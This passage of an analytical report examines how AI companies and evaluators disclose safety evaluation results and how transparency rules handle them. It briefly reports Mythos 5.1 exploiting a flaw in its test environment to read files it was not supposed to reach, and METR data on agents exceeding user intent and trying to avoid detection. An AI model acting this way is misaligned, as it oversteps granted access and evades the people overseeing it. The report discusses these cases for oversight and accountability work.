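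Anthropic's report included a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons but gave no example, so readers couldn't tell whether the questions asked for simple facts or for the planning and reasoning that an attacker would find much harder.

None of the three reports gave an example question for any of the tests. This should be the easiest gap to fill, since a developer can black out the name of a pathogen, and publishing one question out of 33 would do little to contaminate future models. None gave full details of elicitation either. STREAM calls for more of these details than the Frontier Model Forum thinks companies should make public. The best compromise is probably for an independent body to see the details and vouch for them.

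The reports also didn't explain what results would have led the company to a different conclusion. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests, but didn't say how it would have combined the results to reach a higher risk rating. Reed and colleagues accept that companies may have good reasons to weigh the evidence as a whole instead of following a fixed rule. Even so, a company could publish an example set of results that would have worried it.

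All three researchers had helped write STREAM, the standard they were applying. For most tests, two of them graded independently, all three discussed disagreements, and they gave the companies a chance to object. They chose these companies partly because their reports were among the most detailed, and some other companies had published too little to compare. The results therefore probably overstate how much the industry as a whole disclosed in spring 2025. They are also a poor guide to current reports, which tend to be longer.

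### Missing settings in thousands of results

Most published scores appear on leaderboards, in research papers and on company blogs, not in safety reports. Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, built a tool that collects these scores and flags missing information. It covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results from 30 organisations. (The abstract gives 101,843 results and the main text 101,955, which is a small example of the problem the tool is meant to address.)

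The same label can refer to different tests. For example, a claim that GPT-5 scores 99.4% on MATH, a set of competition problems, actually refers to MATH-500, a smaller selection of those problems. The tool traces each score to the subset and scoring rule used to produce it.

To repeat a test, an outsider needs at least the temperature (a setting that controls how random a model's answers are) and the maximum answer length. For tests of agents, they also need the plan and limits of the run. Ghosh and colleagues found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule lacked at least one of these. For agents, the plan and limits were missing every time.

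Developers appeared to disclose fewer settings than outside evaluators. Where both reported a score for the same model on the same benchmark, the developers' entries included none of the basic settings, while the outside evaluators' entries included 16.6% of them on average.

These figures describe what is in the tool's database, which may differ from what an organisation published. The data come from automatic converters, copies of leaderboards and contributions from volunteers. If a company gives the temperature in a footnote and nobody copies it into the database, the tool counts it as missing. The rate of exactly zero for developers is some evidence that this has happened, since at least a few companies have published such settings somewhere.

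The same doubt applies to the finding that the median benchmark had only 10.7% of the recommended documentation, or about 3 of 28 items. The tool takes most of its benchmark descriptions from a separate collection, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching entry there. The median benchmark therefore probably had no entry, so the figure may reflect the collection's coverage more than what benchmark makers wrote. The gap is still a problem for readers, who are unlikely to search more thoroughly than the tool did.

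The evidence on independent checking is stronger, because a second organisation's score is hard to overlook. Only the developer or only outsiders had reported results for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. Of the 181 groups with scores from several organisations, 94 had scores more than 5% apart. Some of these gaps could be due to chance, since the tool uses the same 5% threshold for short and long tests. Others probably come from differences in prompts or settings, but readers can't tell which without the missing details.

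### Two reports from September 2026

Recent model reports from the leading companies are much longer than those of 2025. *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a report card on AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, ranked Anthropic first overall, partly for its relatively strong transparency. OpenAI got the best mark for risk assessment because it ran a broader set of evaluations and worked with outside testers. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received failing grades.

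Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on 1 September, runs to more than 200 pages. It covers Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. The summary and introduction already answer several of STREAM's questions:

| STREAM's question | Anthropic's answer |
|---|---|
| What capability is the concern? | Helping someone with basic training make a known weapon, or replacing the rare experts needed to develop a new one |
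| What did the developer conclude? | The model has the first capability but falls short of the second |
| What did the developer do about it? | It kept the biological safeguards it had used for the previous Fable model |
| Which version did it test? | The final one, unless a section specifies another |
| Which safeguards were active? | Each section identifies the configuration it tested |
| Was there any doubt about the conclusion? | "Some uncertainty", without a reason in the summary |

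The summary describes Mythos 5.1 as having "more permissive safeguards" in biology and cybersecurity, but a later passage describes it as having none. Anthropic also sometimes tests a "helpful-only" version, which it trains without safeguards. A low score on a test of dangerous capabilities is reassuring only if the model wasn't refusing to answer, so readers need to know which version was used in each test.

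A test of online influence campaigns shows why STREAM recommends that companies state in advance what would change their minds. The helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its second level of risk for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test seemed too easy to reveal differences between strong models and used simulated people.

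Both reasons are sensible, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing them. But a company that wanted to avoid a higher rating could have given the same reasons after seeing the score. If Anthropic had recorded before the test that a high score would be inconclusive, readers would have had no reason to suspect that motive. They might also have asked why it was running a test that couldn't confirm the risk.

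OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a dated list of changes. Six days after publishing the report on 3 September, OpenAI clarified which of its alignment tests it had built after training the model. It also removed a chart it thought was confusing. On 22 September it corrected Astra's scores on a set of medical tests that it had configured wrongly the first time.

A list like this is useful because companies often cite scores from one another's reports. Someone who quoted Astra's medical scores in the first two weeks can now find out that those scores were wrong. The list would be more useful if it also kept the old figures, so readers could see how large each correction was.

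Old and new reports can still be hard to compare. OpenAI warns that its tests and scoring methods change over time, and that its figures for earlier models may come from later versions of those models. To measure progress, readers should therefore compare models within one report, where OpenAI has generally given them the same test.

OpenAI also showed how to disclose a test's design without its content. It used AI models to write jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's training to refuse) and measured how well Astra resisted them. Half the jailbreaks came from a model that OpenAI hadn't used to produce training data. Disclosing this gives readers some reason to believe that Astra hadn't simply learned to resist the attacks in the test, without giving attackers any prompts to copy.

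### How much research do the models do?

AI companies have begun to publish measures of how far their models have automated AI research. Outsiders find these measures especially hard to check because the work takes place inside the company.

Anthropic announced in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. A percentage like this depends heavily on how someone counts the work. Suppose Claude leads 26 of 100 tasks. If each of those would take a person one hour and each of the others ten, Claude leads about 3% of the work measured in hours. If the durations are reversed, it leads about 78%.

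The share also doesn't tell readers how much faster research is going. Suppose Claude could do a fraction *s* of the work instantly and people did the rest, one task after another, at their old speed. Research would go faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1-s}$$

With *s* at 0.26, that is about 1.35. The true effect could be smaller if people have to supervise Claude's work. It could be larger if Claude also helps with the tasks it doesn't lead, or if cheap labour lets the company try ideas it would otherwise have skipped.

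Anthropic noted that it had used its own models to rate the work. Under STREAM, a developer that uses a model to grade a biology test should identify the model, describe the grading process, and state whether anyone compared the model's marks with a human's. The same three disclosures apply to Anthropic's ratings. The comparison matters most, because a model might consistently overrate or underrate what Claude contributed. Outsiders can't repeat the comparison without seeing the confidential work.

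OpenAI announced in the same month that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defined this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it. The definition is fairly precise, but OpenAI measured its own system against it. Help Net Security reported that a person still had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the system completed successfully.

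That detail affects how much the claim means. If the system attempted 100 tasks, succeeded at 60 and needed help with 35 of those, it completed only 25 on its own. It could still be described as usually succeeding under human direction, but a manager deciding how many interns to hire would care most about the 25 tasks it completed without help.

Anthropic included other evidence in its September report, such as the ways Mythos 5.1 still falls short of human researchers. It concluded that the model's effect on the speed of its AI research was "in line with current trends", and reported that METR's testing was consistent with this assessment. That conclusion is reassuring only if the current trend is slow, but METR's longer study of the company found that the pace of improvement on well-defined tasks had nearly doubled.

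In *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR proposes working with developers to produce and share better evidence. It would measure how much automation speeds up progress inside a company, analyse the company's internal incidents, and assess whether its agents could do serious harm undetected. An outside evaluator can see confidential work, but the public will learn only as much as the company lets the evaluator publish.

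### What outside evaluators may publish

An evaluator usually has to agree to keep some things confidential before it can test an unreleased model or look at internal data. The company may also want to review the evaluator's report before publication. A review can catch factual mistakes and prevent the evaluator from accidentally revealing a security flaw, but it also gives the company a chance to remove something embarrassing.

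METR's study of Anthropic shows how much can depend on these terms. Anthropic removed most of the best evidence from the published version, but METR was free to tell readers so. Otherwise, readers might have thought the weak evidence that remained was all METR had found. Epoch AI's contract for FrontierMath gave it less freedom to disclose, so early readers couldn't take OpenAI's role into account.

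Sometimes readers learn about an outside evaluator's findings from the developer. In its September report, Anthropic chose to disclose that an external partner had seen Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files it wasn't supposed to reach. Anthropic rated this as low severity and may well have been right, but an evaluator that has to leave the rating to the developer can't tell the public if it disagrees.

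METR has found a partial way around the problem for incidents of this kind. Its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) includes data on how far AI agents went beyond what their users intended and how they tried to avoid detection. Some incidents come from public model reports and METR's own tests, but companies reported others to METR privately. Combining them lets the public learn about incidents that a company might not want to describe under its own name.

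The drawback is that companies decide what to report. If one company tells METR about 20 incidents and another tells it about two, the first may have worse models, better monitoring or more honest staff. The data are therefore more useful for learning what kinds of things go wrong than for comparing companies.

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Any benefit to people outside the companies will depend on whether the evaluators can publish an unfavourable conclusion without permission and reveal that the company removed something. Readers should also know who pays the evaluators and who can end the arrangement. An evaluator who expects the company to renew a contract has a reason to soften the report, even if nobody else edits it.

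McCaslin and colleagues mention an earlier proposal for "audit cards", on which evaluators would record details such as their access to data, the limits on their resources and any independent review. These cards would contain little that could help an attacker or a competitor, so confidentiality is a weak reason not to publish them.

### Official guidance

Governments have also started to advise evaluators on what to publish. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends as much transparency as possible by default. The guidance is part of a series by members of an international network of government evaluators. It also recommends that every evaluator publish the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limits of the results, and any conflicts of interest.

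It then gives three kinds of material that evaluators should consider withholding:

- datasets with dangerous content, such as questions and answers about making weapons
- findings from attacks on a model that would help other people attack it
- test questions that developers might include in training data

Like the Frontier Model Forum, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada recommends tiered disclosure. For a dangerous dataset, it suggests describing how the evaluator built and checked the data, and perhaps publishing invented examples. Evaluators could share working jailbreaks with the model's developer or with government institutes, but not with the public.

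The Canadian advice on contamination is stricter than the typical rule of withholding a few questions. According to the advice, evaluators must withhold a large part of a test to reduce the risk substantially, because developers can use published questions to generate similar ones for training. It does not specify the exact share, but suggests that impartial outside organisations should hold the secret part.

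Under the guidance, almost every result should also have a margin of error. In its example, a model's score of 83 out of 100 questions has a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%, so another model that scores 87 may be no better.

Evaluators could help readers more in this case by also publishing which questions each model got right. If the second model got the same 83 right and four more, it won all four questions on which the models differ. Equally good models would split four such questions that unevenly, in either direction, one time in eight. If the models instead differ on 24 questions and the second model wins 14, equally good models would produce a gap at least that large about half the time. An evaluator can publish these results by question number without revealing the questions.

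In the United States, NIST published an initial draft of its guidance, AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. It is for technical staff at any organisation that tests language models, including companies that only buy and use them. NIST took comments until 31 March but didn't plan to publish them, so readers can't easily see what AI companies asked NIST to change.

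Neither government's guidance is binding, so an evaluator that ignores it may lose some credibility but won't be fined. But governments can revise voluntary guidance quickly when a better method appears. The Canadian department also warns that overly rigid rules could encourage gaming, such as companies filling in every box on a form without telling readers much.

### What the law requires

Anthropic follows a separate compliance framework for the places that regulate its models, and specifically names California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

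California's act took effect on 1 January 2026. Its strictest duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish a report that summarises their risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved.

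The act requires summaries but doesn't specify how detailed they must be. It doesn't mention the number of questions in a test, the human baseline or the elicitation method. A company could probably comply with a report that met very few of STREAM's criteria.

Some information goes only to the state. Companies must regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must also report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. A company's assessment of the risks of automating its own research could therefore reach a state office without the public seeing it.

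A company may redact from its published documents whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. The description helps because a reader who knows that a company removed its elicitation methods can ask an outside evaluator about them. But "trade secrets" is a broad category, and nearly any effective elicitation method has commercial value.

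New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, was amended to follow California's approach closely. On disclosure, it differs mainly in setting a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting safety incidents to the state.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. The code of practice is a voluntary way to show compliance, and companies that don't sign it must show compliance by other means.

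A company that signs the code gives the EU's AI Office much more than it has to give the public. Its report to the office must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and describe foreseeable conditions under which the company's reasons for considering the model acceptable would no longer hold. These requirements closely match what Reed and colleagues couldn't find in any of the three public reports: example questions and the results that would have changed the company's conclusion. The report to the office must also describe how the company has used the model to develop other models, which bears directly on research automation.

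The company publishes a summary of these documents, but only as far as one is needed to assess or reduce serious risks. It can leave out anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

| Rules | Status | For the public | For authorities or trusted bodies | Reasons for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM | Voluntary | Details of each chemical or biological benchmark | Sensitive details, which the recipient then vouches for | Security risks and proprietary methods |
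| Canadian guidance | Voluntary | Purpose, method, settings, limits and conflicts of interest | Dangerous data and attack methods | Misuse and contamination |
| EU code | Voluntary way to meet a binding duty | Summaries, where needed | Full framework and model report, with samples | Safeguards and commercial secrets |
| California's act | Binding | Risk framework and a report on each new model | Internal-use risk summaries and incident reports | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security and other laws |

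The binding rules require the most disclosure to authorities and the least to outside experts. This is reasonable for details that could help an attacker. It makes less sense for a human baseline or a margin of error, because a university statistician could also use these and would have more time than a regulator to look for mistakes.

None of these rules requires anyone to publish a model that forecasts AI progress. The EU code comes closest, asking companies to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level they have reached, and to explain their assumptions and uncertainties. STREAM also asks for a prediction of how a model's performance might improve over the next three to six months. Both concern a company's forecasts about its own models, and companies send their EU estimates to the AI Office.

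An independent group like the AI Futures Project has no such duty, and it published its equations and code voluntarily. An AI company that builds a better forecasting model from its private data can keep the equations to itself. In 1975, Britain's Parliament required the Treasury to let the public run its model of the economy, but the Treasury was a government department and the model used public money.
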